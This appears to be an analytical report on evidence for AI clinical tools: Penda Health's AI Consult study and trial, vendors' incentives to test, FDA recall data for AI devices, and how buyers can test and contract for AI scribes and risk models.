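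NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* gives the example of Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer who thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow alert flagged his raised heart rate, with an instruction to check his heart. She heard a sign of a possible heart defect, which a specialist later confirmed.

### The first version

AI Consult also entered clinics before anyone outside Penda had validated it. Penda introduced the first version in February 2024 after in-house testing. Clinicians had to press a button to get advice, and Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that they mostly pressed it when a case seemed difficult. The tool therefore had little chance to catch mistakes clinicians made when they felt confident. Even so, its use rose from 4%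 to 47% of visits in eight months, for a total of 56,050 visits.

Penda's quality team audited 100 of the first version's answers and found no harmful ones. A panel of Kenyan physicians later reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 for *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). The panel found potentially harmful advice in 115 visits (7.8%), including 37 with major safety concerns. At that rate, an audit of 100 answers would almost certainly have found several potentially harmful ones, so the two groups probably applied different standards. Follow-up found no patients harmed by the advice.

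The researchers calculated that clinicians followed 58% of the harmful advice, at least in part, but only 22% of the beneficial advice. Some of the difference may come from how the panel counted. When the researchers rechecked the major cases, they found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment the clinician had already chosen. A clinician can follow that kind of advice without changing her plan, but she has to change it to follow a correction.

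### The 2025 study

The second version checks every visit automatically. From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave it to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. After some departures, 57 clinicians had the tool and 49 did not. For those 49, the software ran in "shadow mode", recording the alerts it would have shown.

Korom and colleagues give the number of visits as 39,849, but the counts in their table, 20,589 with the tool and 18,990 without, add up to 39,579. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) gives the number of visits with the tool as 20,859, which would make the total 39,849, so somebody probably swapped two digits. The mistake is too small to matter to the results.

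A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits. They did not know which clinicians had the tool, or that the study was about AI. They scored each part of the visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The table shows how much less common errors were among clinicians with the tool, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The main result is for March and April, after clinicians had a month to get used to the tool.

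| Type of error | Reduction in February | Reduction in March and April |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

These are relative reductions. The paper also reports that clinicians using the tool made one fewer diagnostic error per 18.1 visits and one fewer treatment error per 13.9 visits. Together, these figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. That is a useful improvement, but the raters still found treatment errors in almost half of the visits with the tool.

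The study did not show that the tool improved patients' recovery. Penda calls patients eight days after a visit, and 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. Chance could easily explain the difference, and only about 39% of patients answered. Patients' reports may also be a poor measure of the quality of care. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who had received only appropriate ones (7.9% compared with 12.3%), perhaps because they had wanted the medicines.

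Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, and Penda found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm. Two patients in these reports died, and the software had generated red alerts for both. One was a young adult with chest pain whose clinician was in the group without the tool, so the alerts stayed hidden. The other was a baby with low oxygen whose clinician was in the group with the tool, but the visit was in early February, when red alerts did not reliably appear on clinicians' screens.

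### Why the results improved in March

Penda measured how often clinicians left a serious problem uncorrected by the share of visits in which the last alert in any category was still red. At the start, this share was 35–40% among clinicians both with and without the tool. By the end of the study, it had fallen to 20% among those with the tool and was still about 40% among the others.

Early on, the software slowed down when many clinicians used it at once, so advice could arrive after they had made a decision. Penda rewrote the code to bring the average response time below three seconds. It also changed the tool's instructions to stop it prompting clinicians for information the clinics don't routinely collect, such as children's blood pressure.

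Other obstacles came from clinicians' habits. Some wrote their notes after sending the patient to the pharmacy, too late for an alert about the prescription to be of much use. Penda coached them to write during the visit. Penda had also found in earlier testing that clinicians were reluctant to reverse a plan they had already explained to a patient, so the tool checks each field as soon as the clinician leaves it.

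From March, Penda promoted the tool. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained it and coached others, and managers discussed real cases in which an alert had improved care. Penda also told clinicians how often they left alerts red and how they ranked against their peers. Clinicians could leave fewer alerts red by rewording their notes without changing the treatment, so a drop in red alerts does not by itself prove that care improved. But the raters, who never saw the alerts, also found fewer errors.

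The study can't show which of these changes mattered most, because Penda made several of them within a few weeks and clinicians were gaining experience at the same time. The confidence intervals for February and the later period also overlap, so chance may explain part of the improvement. The fall in ignored alerts is stronger evidence that Penda's work helped.

GPT-4o would have scored about the same on a medical benchmark in February as in April. Testing the model alone could not have revealed that advice was arriving too late or that clinicians were dismissing it. OpenAI concluded from the study that "model performance is no longer the limiting factor". The ignored alerts partly support this conclusion, but the physicians who reviewed the first version found that some of the model's advice was unsafe.

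### The randomised trial

A larger test of patient outcomes began four days after the study ended. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that enrolled 9,691 patients at all 16 clinics between 22 April and 16 July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to use the tool and 51 to use the ordinary record system. Callers telephoned patients after three and 14 days without knowing which group each patient was in.

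The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, having a missed diagnosis or dying. Treatment failure occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). A ratio below 1 favours the tool, but the interval includes 1, so the trial did not show a benefit.

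The raw count of treatment failures slightly favours the control group and the adjusted result favours the tool, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, had 1,088 patients in the group with the tool and only 401 in the control group. If patients at such a clinic are more likely to return unwell for unrelated reasons, the raw count makes the tool look worse than it is. Adjustment is the right approach, but NPR reported only the adjusted estimate, a "23% decrease in treatment failures", which could leave readers thinking that fewer patients in the group with the tool had failures.

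The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. The researchers designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. Their best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Bilal Mateen, a co-author and the chief AI officer of PATH, the non-profit that sponsored the trial, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. Many primary care patients have conditions that clear up by themselves, so even a much better clinical decision often makes no difference to how they feel two weeks later.

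Clinicians' records did improve. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the tool (1.28 to 2.36), while the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high (1.25 to 2.34). The trial found no clear difference in whether clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly or started treatment for high blood pressure, but those comparisons were too imprecise to rule out an improvement in prescribing.

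The physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They judged the advice definitely or mostly safe in 91.8% and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases and ignored it in 23.2%. Unlike Penda in March, the researchers added no new incentives to use the tool, so the trial may understate what the tool can do with active coaching. The trial is arguably a better guide to what would happen in clinics that introduce the tool without that support.

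### How far the evidence goes

OpenAI supplied the model, paid for the 2025 study, selected the physicians who rated the visits and helped to analyse the results. Seven of the 18 authors worked for OpenAI and ten others for Penda. The raters did not know which group each visit belonged to, which reduced the scope for bias, and the authors published their analysis code but not the patient data. The trial is the best answer to doubts about OpenAI's role, because it found better diagnoses and treatment plans using a different panel, the Gates Foundation paid for it, and OpenAI had no part in its design or analysis. It was not fully independent of Penda, because three of its authors worked there.

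In both studies, the physicians judged care from clinicians' notes. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, and by the end of the 2025 study their notes typically ran to 600 characters, compared with 490 without the tool. A clinician who had always asked about allergies but had only just started recording the answer would appear to have improved. This could explain part of the large drop in history-taking errors. It explains the drop in wrong diagnoses less convincingly, because a longer note would not necessarily hide a wrong diagnosis.

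The physicians often disagreed with each other about what counted as an error. Random disagreement usually makes a real difference harder to detect, so it is unlikely to have created the result. Two newer OpenAI models also rated the visits. GPT-4.1's ratings showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 12.7% in the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have learned to write notes that a language model rates favorably, which is a reason for caution about replacing physicians with automated raters.

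Both studies took place in one private urban network with good digital records and regular training. Penda had already raised its adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90% with a simpler system. Clinics with lower standards have more errors to prevent, but may lack the internet connection, laboratory tests or medicines needed to act on an alert.

GPT-4o is also an old model now. A newer model would probably give better advice, but the studies don't show whether clinicians would be more likely to follow it.

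### Time and money

Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit, so device law did not require the trial. Running the tool cost about four US cents per patient, or $16,000 a year for Penda's 400,000 annual visits, excluding engineering, training and clinicians' time. In the 2025 study, visits took a median of 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. An extra 3.4 minutes per visit would add almost 23,000 hours of work a year, which would cost far more than the software. The trial found a median of 11 minutes in both groups, so it is uncertain how much time the tool adds.

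Neither study's total cost is public, but two grants for similar work give a rough idea. The Gates Foundation's *eHealth Africa* (2024) lists $220,123 for a nine-month study in Nigeria, and the Gates Foundation's *Ecole Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne* (2024) lists $6.1 million for a 35-month evaluation in five African countries. MD Anderson spent about ten times the larger grant on its Watson project.

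| Product | Period measured | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| AI Consult, 2025 study | From introducing the second version to publishing results | 25 weeks |
| AI Consult, randomised trial | From the first patient to publication | 14 months |
| ChatGPT Health | From first users to wide release, with no published study of its users | 28 weeks |
| Watson for Oncology | From first sales to 2017, with no completed study of its effect on patients | About three years |
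| Epic's revised sepsis model | From release to the first large published test | More than three years |

The comparison favors Penda in some ways. A sore throat usually clears up within two weeks, whereas it may take years to show that a cancer treatment works. Penda also owned the clinics, saw over 1,000 patients a day and already kept the records the researchers needed. Still, OpenAI spent longer preparing ChatGPT Health for wide release than it and Penda took to run and publish the 2025 study.

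PATH (2025) expected the trial's results by the end of that year, but they appeared in June 2026. Enrolment took only 12 weeks, so most of the delay came during follow-up, expert review, analysis and publication.

In January 2026, five months before the trial was published, OpenAI and the Gates Foundation announced a $50 million programme to bring AI tools to 1,000 African primary care clinics by 2028 (Adegoke, 2026, *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa*). If the programme introduced its tools at half of the clinics first, it could compare far more patients than the trial did. A thousand clinics that each saw 20 patients a day would reach Mateen's figure of 139,000 patients in a week, though following up those patients would take much longer.

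## Does commercial pressure explain the early releases?

OpenAI wanted both AI Consult and ChatGPT Health to succeed, so commercial pressure alone can't explain why only one had a controlled study. A fuller explanation would compare what a vendor gains by releasing immediately with what it gains by testing first.

### When testing pays for the vendor

A vendor that tests before release pays for the test and gives up income while it runs. In return, it may find a serious fault and avoid its share of the damage. The rule below illustrates this trade-off with invented numbers, and no company is known to use it. The vendor tests first when:

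s × p × L > C + g × T

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| s | The vendor's share of the loss | 0.1 |
| p | The chance that the test finds, and so prevents, a serious fault | 0.1 |
| L | The total loss the fault would cause | $50m |
| C | The cost of the test | $1m |
| g | The vendor's monthly gain from early release | $0.5m |
| T | Months of delay | 6 |

With these numbers, the test saves the vendor $0.5m on average (0.1 × 0.1 × $50m) but costs $4m ($1m plus six months at $0.5m a month), so the vendor releases without testing. A vendor acting in good faith could believe there is a one-in-ten chance of finding a serious fault and still expect to lose $3.5m by testing.

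For society, the entire loss counts, so s drops out, and the cost of delay is the monthly benefit that users miss, b, rather than the vendor's lost income. Society should therefore test first when p × L is greater than C + b × T. The test now saves $5m on average. If users would gain $0.3m a month from the product, testing costs $2.8m and is worth it. If they would gain $1m a month, testing costs $7m, and releasing at once is better. The vendor releases at once in both cases, and in the second that is also the best choice for society, so an early release doesn't prove that a company put profit ahead of patients.

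A quicker test wouldn't change this vendor's decision, because the test's $1m cost alone is twice what it would save the vendor. Bearing a larger share of the loss would change the decision, but only if that share exceeded 80%.

Vendors may bear far less than the full loss when their products cause harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the maker of a faulty model is hard to hold liable under product-liability law, and that contracts divide losses between the maker and the organisation using the model without covering the person harmed. The person who approves the last step is more exposed to liability; with an AI scribe, that is the doctor who signs the note. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), the vendor's share of the loss also shrinks when harm is spread thinly or appears late, as it can when a scribe leaves something out of a note.

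The gain from releasing early can also be much larger than $0.5m a month. *Product Recalls and New Product Development*, a study of American medical device companies, found that a company that recalled one of its own products took up to 43 days longer to develop new ones and lost more than $10m in revenue as a result. That is roughly $7m a month, although revenue overstates profit. Companies developed new products faster after a competitor's recall, but only if they were publicly traded or sold a broad range of products. This suggests that such companies adjust their pace to commercial opportunities.

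Testing costs more when a product serves many fields. A vendor whose model serves 20 fields would spend $20m to run a $1m test in each, but it could start selling in all of them with a single launch. Testing in more fields could also prevent more losses, so the number of fields would matter less if they were all equally dangerous. But suppose only medicine is dangerous, and the vendor earns $0.5m a month from each field. Delaying the whole product for six months to test it in medicine would cost $60m in income. The vendor would refuse even if it had to pay for all the medical harm, because the test would reduce those payments by only $5m. A company that sold only the medical product and had to pay for all the harm would run the same test, because it would lose $3m in income and spend $1m on the test.

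A vendor that serves many fields could launch in the others and hold back from medicine. That works for a separate product such as ChatGPT Health, but less well for ordinary ChatGPT, which people can ask about anything, including medicine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly says that because general models are used across many sectors, it is hard for developers to know all the applications and very difficult to test the models comprehensively before release.

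Competition doesn't always reduce spending on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that supplies a language model to several competing firms. In the basic version, only those firms pay for accidents. They generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs than its rivals. The provider may invest too little because it doesn't receive the full value of the safety it adds.

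This resembles what happened with Whisper, where OpenAI issued a warning and Nabla spent $5m on a modified version. But Tsoy's result depends on accidents costing the firm money, through penalties or a damaged reputation, and a scribe company loses nothing when its software invents a sentence that no doctor notices.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

If pressure to launch leads companies to test less, products from the companies under the most pressure should have more faults after release. Recalls, in which a company formally corrects or withdraws a faulty device, are a rough measure of these faults. Lee and colleagues examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Companies had recalled 60 of them a total of 182 times.

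| | Publicly traded companies | Private companies |
|---|---|---|
| Share of devices | 53.2% | 46.8% |
| Share of recalls | 91.8% | 8.2% |
| Share of recalled units | 98.7% | 1.3% |

After adjusting for clearance year and medical specialty, the researchers found that the odds of a recall were 5.9 times as high for public companies' devices as for private companies' (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 14.6). The odds were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation as for those with it (1.6 to 4.7). Because recalls are rare, their odds are close to their probabilities.

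The second result fits the idea that skipping tests leaves faults in place. The first is harder to interpret, because the analysis also adjusted for validation. If investor pressure caused recalls by making public companies skip validation, that adjustment should have weakened the link between public ownership and recalls, but a large link remained. Pressure may lead to faults in ways that the FDA's short summaries of validation don't capture, or public companies may differ from private ones in some other way that affects recalls.

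The most obvious difference is sales. A fault that appears once in 100,000 uses will almost certainly appear in a device that hospitals use a million times, but has only about a one-in-ten chance of appearing in one they use 10,000 times. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, warned that problems are more likely to come to light in heavily used devices, and that earlier studies had not adjusted for this. Lee and colleagues didn't adjust for it either. Their own figures suggest that it matters, since the average recall by a public company covered about seven times as many units as one by a private company.

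Public companies may also be better at reporting faults, perhaps because they have larger compliance departments. Reporting is uneven. Manufacturers must tell the FDA within 30 days about malfunctions that could injure someone, but a review of 4.4 million reports found that they are often late (Association of Health Care Journalists, *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events, study says*, 2025).

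Recalls also depend on managers' decisions. *CEO Stock Ownership, Recall Timing, and Stock Market Penalties* analysed 2,144 recalls by 50 public device companies and found that companies whose chief executives owned more stock were slower to recall faulty devices, especially when the fault was severe. A company with few recalls may therefore have good devices, or managers who are slow to recall faulty ones. Recall counts also miss some dangerous products. Dubin and colleagues give the example of Essure, a sterilisation device that Bayer took off the market without a formal recall.

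Hardware is another possible explanation. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices, 43 of which companies had recalled.

| Type of device | Number | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 664 | 2.1% |
| Software combined with a physical device | 239 | 12.1% |
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 2.6% |
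| No clinical study | 218 | 7.8% |
| Information on clinical studies missing | 180 | 7.2% |

In the raw figures, companies recalled devices without a clinical study three times as often as devices with one. Most of that difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for hardware and other characteristics. For one typical kind of device, they estimated that the risk of recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one. Missing information raised the rate of recall by a factor of 1.39, but the 95% interval was 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no link. Hardware raised it by a factor of 4.45 (1.92 to 10.66). The method shrinks weak effects towards zero, so it may understate the value of a clinical study.

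Ren and colleagues did not look at who owned the companies. But public companies probably make more of the scanners and other machines, so hardware could account for some of their extra recalls. At least 27 of the 182 recalls in Lee's study were for physical or biochemical hazards, which testing an algorithm would be unlikely to prevent. The two studies also used the same FDA list a few months apart, so the second reanalyzes largely the same devices.

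Clinical studies did not prevent every recall. Windecker, Baj and colleagues, who assembled the list of 903 devices, found in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025) that 13 of the 43 recalled devices had a reported clinical study. Only four of those 13 devices came with details of the study's design.

There is better evidence that financial pressure can damage products in general. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Penny Wise and Pound Foolish*, found more recalls at companies suspected of changing their operations to meet earnings targets. The link was stronger where managers had more to gain from meeting the targets and weaker where customers had more power. One would expect this pattern if the pressure were causing the faults. The study isn't about AI, but it makes Lee and colleagues' suggestion about investors more believable.

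Regulation may matter more than commercial pressure. Tinglong Dai, one of Lee's co-authors, told MedTech Dive that clinical testing is "not required, and so people don't do it". Drug companies have a similar profit motive and lose money with every month of delay, but they run large trials because the FDA won't approve a new drug without them.

Abulibdeh and colleagues found that only three of 1,357 authorised AI devices had a registered trial focused on patient outcomes. In radiology, three of 1,059 devices had a registered trial of any kind. Industry sponsored 32 of the 34 trials found across all specialties, and 28 of them mainly measured accuracy or another indirect sign of benefit. Companies evidently can run trials of AI devices, but few do so when the law does not require it.

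All of these studies cover FDA-authorised devices. Most general AI products are not on the FDA's list, so they have no recalls to count. The recall figures are therefore only an analogy for products such as ChatGPT Health.

### The argument for releasing early

Waiting for evidence can harm patients who have a serious need and no good alternative. After the Michigan study of Epic's sepsis model, the company cited published research in which the model had cut the odds of dying from sepsis by 44% and brought antibiotics forward by about 40 minutes, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*. If 20% of septic patients would otherwise die, that cut would lower mortality to about 12%. A hospital that treated 500 septic patients in six months would have almost 40 more deaths if it waited that long for a test.

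That would be an overwhelming reason to release early if the benefit were real and the hospital knew about it in advance, but a hospital needs validation to find out. The rule treats b as a known number, but the benefit of an unvalidated product is uncertain and may be zero. Epic's first model ranked patients no better than guessing once researchers excluded scores produced after treatment began, so it is hard to believe that a 44% reduction would hold generally.

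Existing use is a better argument for products such as ChatGPT Health. It lowers L in the rule, because only harm beyond what people would have suffered with ordinary ChatGPT counts as a loss. The vendor still needs some evidence that the new version is safer, but comparing it with the old one is easier than proving that the product improves health.

Some faults also appear only in practice, such as the late advice that Penda had to fix. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2022), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, model a company that experiments before releasing a product, continues to learn about it after release and withdraws it if enough bad news arrives. They conclude that making companies liable for harm can discourage products that bring large benefits to other people.

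In the earlier example, a vendor that had to pay for the whole loss would test first, because testing would save it $5m and cost $4m. But if users would gain $1m a month from the product, society would be better off with an immediate release. The vendor would still wait because it receives only half of the benefit of releasing early.

Learning after release works only if someone can detect problems and act on them. Nabla's software deletes the audio that would reveal an invented sentence. More than 100 organisations were still using Epic's original model almost three years after the company replaced it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that fixing problems after release is difficult because it disrupts operations, and that current measures for doing so have limited effect.

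In *From code to care in hours*, Pujol, Oettl and colleagues (2026) argue that waiting for a perfect product can be unethical when patients suffer from inefficient care. They propose an approach called "go fast and fix things", which aims to keep the speed without losing the checks. Developers would first write down the intended use, the required accuracy and the acceptable failures, then test the tool on real data in isolation from the main records system, and audit it continuously once it was in use.

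Even this proposal wouldn't justify most of the early releases described here. Pujol and colleagues would fast-track administrative tools, such as those that sort emails or summarise meetings, but they want rigorous validation for tools that predict sepsis or recommend drug doses. Epic's model and Watson for Oncology belong in the second group.

### How directly each case shows commercial pressure

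The seven cases provide very different amounts of evidence about motive. In the table, "direct" means a document records business reasons for a decision about testing, and "documented incentive" means a company paid for adoption. "Circumstantial" means a company stood to gain and the order of events is consistent with commercial pressure, but also with other explanations.

| Case | Most relevant evidence | Grade |
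|---|---|---|
| Watson for Oncology | An IBM manager advised against a rigorous study because of the risk to the business | Direct |
| Epic's sepsis model | Epic paid hospitals that adopted its algorithms | Documented incentive |
| ChatGPT Health | OpenAI widened the release after an outside test found faults, without publishing a retest | Circumstantial |
| Pieces | The company advertised a very low error rate while seeking customers and investors | Circumstantial |
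| Whisper and Nabla | Nabla expanded fast with a scribe based on a model whose maker advised against high-risk uses | Circumstantial |
| Ontario's AI scribes | The buyer gave accuracy 20 of 530 points and local presence 159 | Weak as evidence about vendors |
| AI Consult | Penda and OpenAI compared the tool with ordinary care as they introduced it | Counterexample |

These grades are based on public evidence, which may not reflect the pressure inside each company. Reporters obtained IBM's slides, but nobody has published comparable documents from the other companies. Even the slides show only why a manager didn't want a test, not why IBM started selling Watson.

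Becker's Hospital Review describes the programme of payments to hospitals as part of Epic's push to expand the use of its AI products, so the payments had a commercial aim. This doesn't establish that Epic would have validated the model more thoroughly without that aim.

Among the circumstantial cases, the order of events most strongly suggests commercial pressure for ChatGPT Health, because OpenAI knew about the faults before the July release. Pieces may have made an error with a percent sign. Nabla retrained Whisper to address its known weaknesses, which an indifferent company wouldn't have done. In Ontario, the commercial aim was mainly the government's, and much of the hurry came from doctors who wanted less paperwork.

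There is therefore good evidence that commercial pressure was a reason for avoiding a test in one case, and it plausibly contributed to early release in several others. The public record doesn't show that a company in any of the seven cases would have waited for validation if it had less to gain.

AI Consult helps explain why a company with the same motive might behave differently. Penda lost little by delaying because half of its clinicians had the tool during the study. In the rule, C was low because Penda already kept the necessary records, and s, its share of the loss, was relatively high because harm to patients in its own clinics would have damaged its business.

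The rule leaves out the risk that a bad result will reduce sales, which seems to have mattered to IBM. Watson was already on sale in 2017, so a study wouldn't have delayed its release, but the manager was worried about what the study might find. Even a cheap, quick test carries this risk, and a company can avoid it by not running the test or by keeping the result private.

The same risk may apply to ChatGPT Health. A retest would have been cheap and quick, so neither cost nor delay explains why OpenAI published none in July. It may have run one privately. It may have worried about another bad headline or believed that its newer models had made the old test irrelevant. Its internal test results and staff messages about them could show which explanation is right, but they aren't public.

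## Which checks found the faults, and when

A company that worries about what a test might find can decline to run it, and patients then depend on someone else who can. The table shows who found the fault in each of the seven cases.

| Case | Check that found the fault | Who made it | When | Access it needed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watson for Oncology | Complaints about unsafe advice | Customers and IBM's own specialists | After sales began | Use of the product | IBM kept selling; journalists published the complaints a year later |
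| Epic's sepsis model | Comparison of alerts with patients' records | Researchers at the University of Michigan, a customer | After release | Records and stored scores | Epic released a revised model 17 months later |
| Whisper and Nabla | Transcribing the same recordings twice | Academic researchers | After Whisper's release | The public model and an archive of recordings | Nabla tested its version on 187 clips |
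| Pieces | Investigation of an advertised error rate | Texas attorney general | After release | Company documents and an interview | Pieces agreed to explain any rate it advertises |
| Ontario's AI scribes | Notes from two simulated visits | Clinicians scoring the bids | Before approval | Vendors' cooperation | Ontario approved 20 vendors with faulty notes |
| ChatGPT Health | 960 answers to written cases | Researchers at Mount Sinai | After the limited launch, before the wide one | What any user had | OpenAI widened the release without publishing a retest |
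| AI Consult | Comparison of clinicians with and without the tool | Penda and OpenAI | During introduction | Clinic records and hidden alerts | Penda sped up the tool and coached its staff |

### Outsiders, auditors and buyers

People outside the company found the main fault in four of the seven cases (Epic, Whisper, Pieces and ChatGPT Health), each time after release. This share is not a general rate, because a fault that a company finds and repairs before release usually leaves no public record. Insiders also knew of two faults early, but the products still reached hospitals. IBM's specialists had collected examples of unsafe advice, and OpenAI had listed hallucination among Whisper's faults before Nabla launched its scribe.

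How soon a fault became public seems to have depended partly on access. Mount Sinai's researchers could test ChatGPT Health with the same access as any user, and they published 47 days after the launch. Michigan's researchers needed patients' records and stored scores, which only a customer has. The complaints about Watson were in internal slides, and the public learned of them about four years after the first sales. Access is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because ChatGPT Health also attracted far more attention than a hospital product would.

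Auditors found clinical faults only when someone else had already looked for them. The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin's abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn't follow standard procedures* (2017) reported that auditors at MD Anderson found the hospital had skirted purchasing rules. They did not examine the science. Ontario's auditors were no better qualified to judge a medical note, but they could report invented findings and wrong drugs because clinicians had recorded them while scoring the bids. A buyer that includes a clinical test in its tender therefore also creates a record of any faults found, which later auditors can use.

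A Danish hospital and Ontario both had test results before deciding whether to buy. The hospital found that Watson disagreed with its doctors about most patients, and turned it down. Ontario's evaluators found serious faults, but vendors could make up the lost points by having a local headquarters. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but the outcomes clearly differed because a bad result could stop the purchase in Denmark and almost never could in Ontario.

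### Tests before purchase

A hospital can get realistic evidence about a tool before anyone relies on it by running it silently. The hospital connects the tool to live records and stores each score with the time, but doesn't show the scores to staff. After a few months, it compares the scores with what happened to the patients. Mass General Brigham did this for almost six months with Epic's revised sepsis model.

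Silent running has two advantages over a test on old records. The tool has only the data that has arrived by that moment, with any gaps and with late blood results still missing. Its alerts also can't change the care that researchers later use to judge it. Ostermayer and colleagues could not rule out such an effect in Houston, where the alerts were live.

The drawback of silent running is that some of the warnings hidden from clinicians will be right. One of the patients who died during Penda's 2025 study had set off red alerts that the clinician couldn't see, though nobody can know whether seeing them would have helped. A hospital should therefore decide in advance how many cases it needs, and end the silent run when it has them. Silent running also can't show whether staff will act on alerts, and getting them to do so was one of Penda's main problems.

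Local validation checks scores against patients, and its result depends on how the hospital defines a case, which cut-off it picks and which scores it counts. Tuttle and colleagues got very different AUCs from the same patients, depending on whether they counted one score per stay or all of them. The hospital should write down these choices before it looks at the data, because otherwise it could choose the method that gives the more flattering figure.

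A vendor's own test can replace a local one only if its sample resembles the buyer's patients, and buyers don't always check whether it does. In the same report that covered the scribes, the Auditor General of Ontario described a facial-recognition service that the vendor had tested on a sample that was too small and did not represent Ontario's population. The ministry had not followed this up.

For AI scribes, a buyer can set a minimum accuracy score that high scores on other criteria can't offset. The pass mark has to allow for chance. In a hypothetical example, a clinician checks 50 notes from each vendor, and the buyer wants to distinguish vendors with serious errors in 2% of notes from those with serious errors in 10%.

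| Pass mark | Chance that a 2% vendor passes | Chance that a 10% vendor passes |
|---|---|---|
| No serious errors in 50 notes | 36% | 0.5% |
| At most two | 92% | 11% |

Requiring zero errors would reject nearly two thirds of the better vendors. Allowing two errors would keep most of them and still reject almost nine in ten of the worse ones.

Live demonstrations stop vendors from editing the results. The buyer plays a recording that the vendor has never heard and keeps the note exactly as the software produces it. Playing the recording twice helps expose invented text, which *Careless Whisper* found tends to change between runs. Few buyers would sit through 50 demonstrations for every vendor, but they could watch a handful and run the remaining recordings themselves.

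### Terms to settle in the contract

After buying a product, a hospital needs data to check it and the power to act on what it finds. Both are easier to get before the hospital signs the contract.

If the vendor of an AI scribe deletes each recording at once, nobody can check the note against what was said in the visit, even if the contract grants audit rights. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* suggests that buyers ask how long a supplier keeps each type of data, including audio, for review and audit. The contract can then require the supplier to keep recordings for a minimum period, at least for a sample of visits.

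Under the same guidance, health organisations should collect and analyse their monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. Pieces' customers had no such check on the company's error rate. An audit clause must also cover accuracy. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* comes from the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which works with health systems and technology companies on common practices. Its audit right covers a vendor's compliance with the data use agreement, and such an audit wouldn't reveal an allergy the AI had invented.

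Vendors replace their models often, so a good result in spring may not describe the product in autumn. A buyer can keep a fixed set of test cases with agreed answers and rerun it at every update, if the vendor has to announce updates. *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter from NHS England and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), told boards to secure rights to monitor performance and audit compliance throughout a contract, including when the AI model changes.

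A withdrawal clause lets the buyer switch the product off and stop paying if accuracy falls below an agreed level. The buyer has to be able to measure that accuracy, which is another reason to collect data independently. A liability clause gives the vendor more reason to test by making it pay part of the loss from an error, but it doesn't remove the hospital's duty to the patient. NHS England warns that an NHS organisation may remain liable if nobody can establish that another party is, or if the supplier has too little insurance. Courts have decided few such cases.

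### How many hospitals test

The American Hospital Association surveys hospitals about their technology each year, and about half responded in 2024. In *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) found that 71% used predictive AI, which produces risk scores. Of those, 82% had tested at least some of their models for accuracy on their own data. Another 15% didn't know whether they had, which leaves about 3% that said they had tested none.

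Testing most or all models is less common, especially among hospitals that don't belong to a larger group. The last three columns below give shares of the hospitals that use predictive AI.

| Type of hospital | Uses predictive AI | Tested most or all models for accuracy | Tested most or all for bias | Monitored most or all in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71% | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 86% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
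| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Critical access (very small and remote) | 50% | 59% | 47% | 47% |

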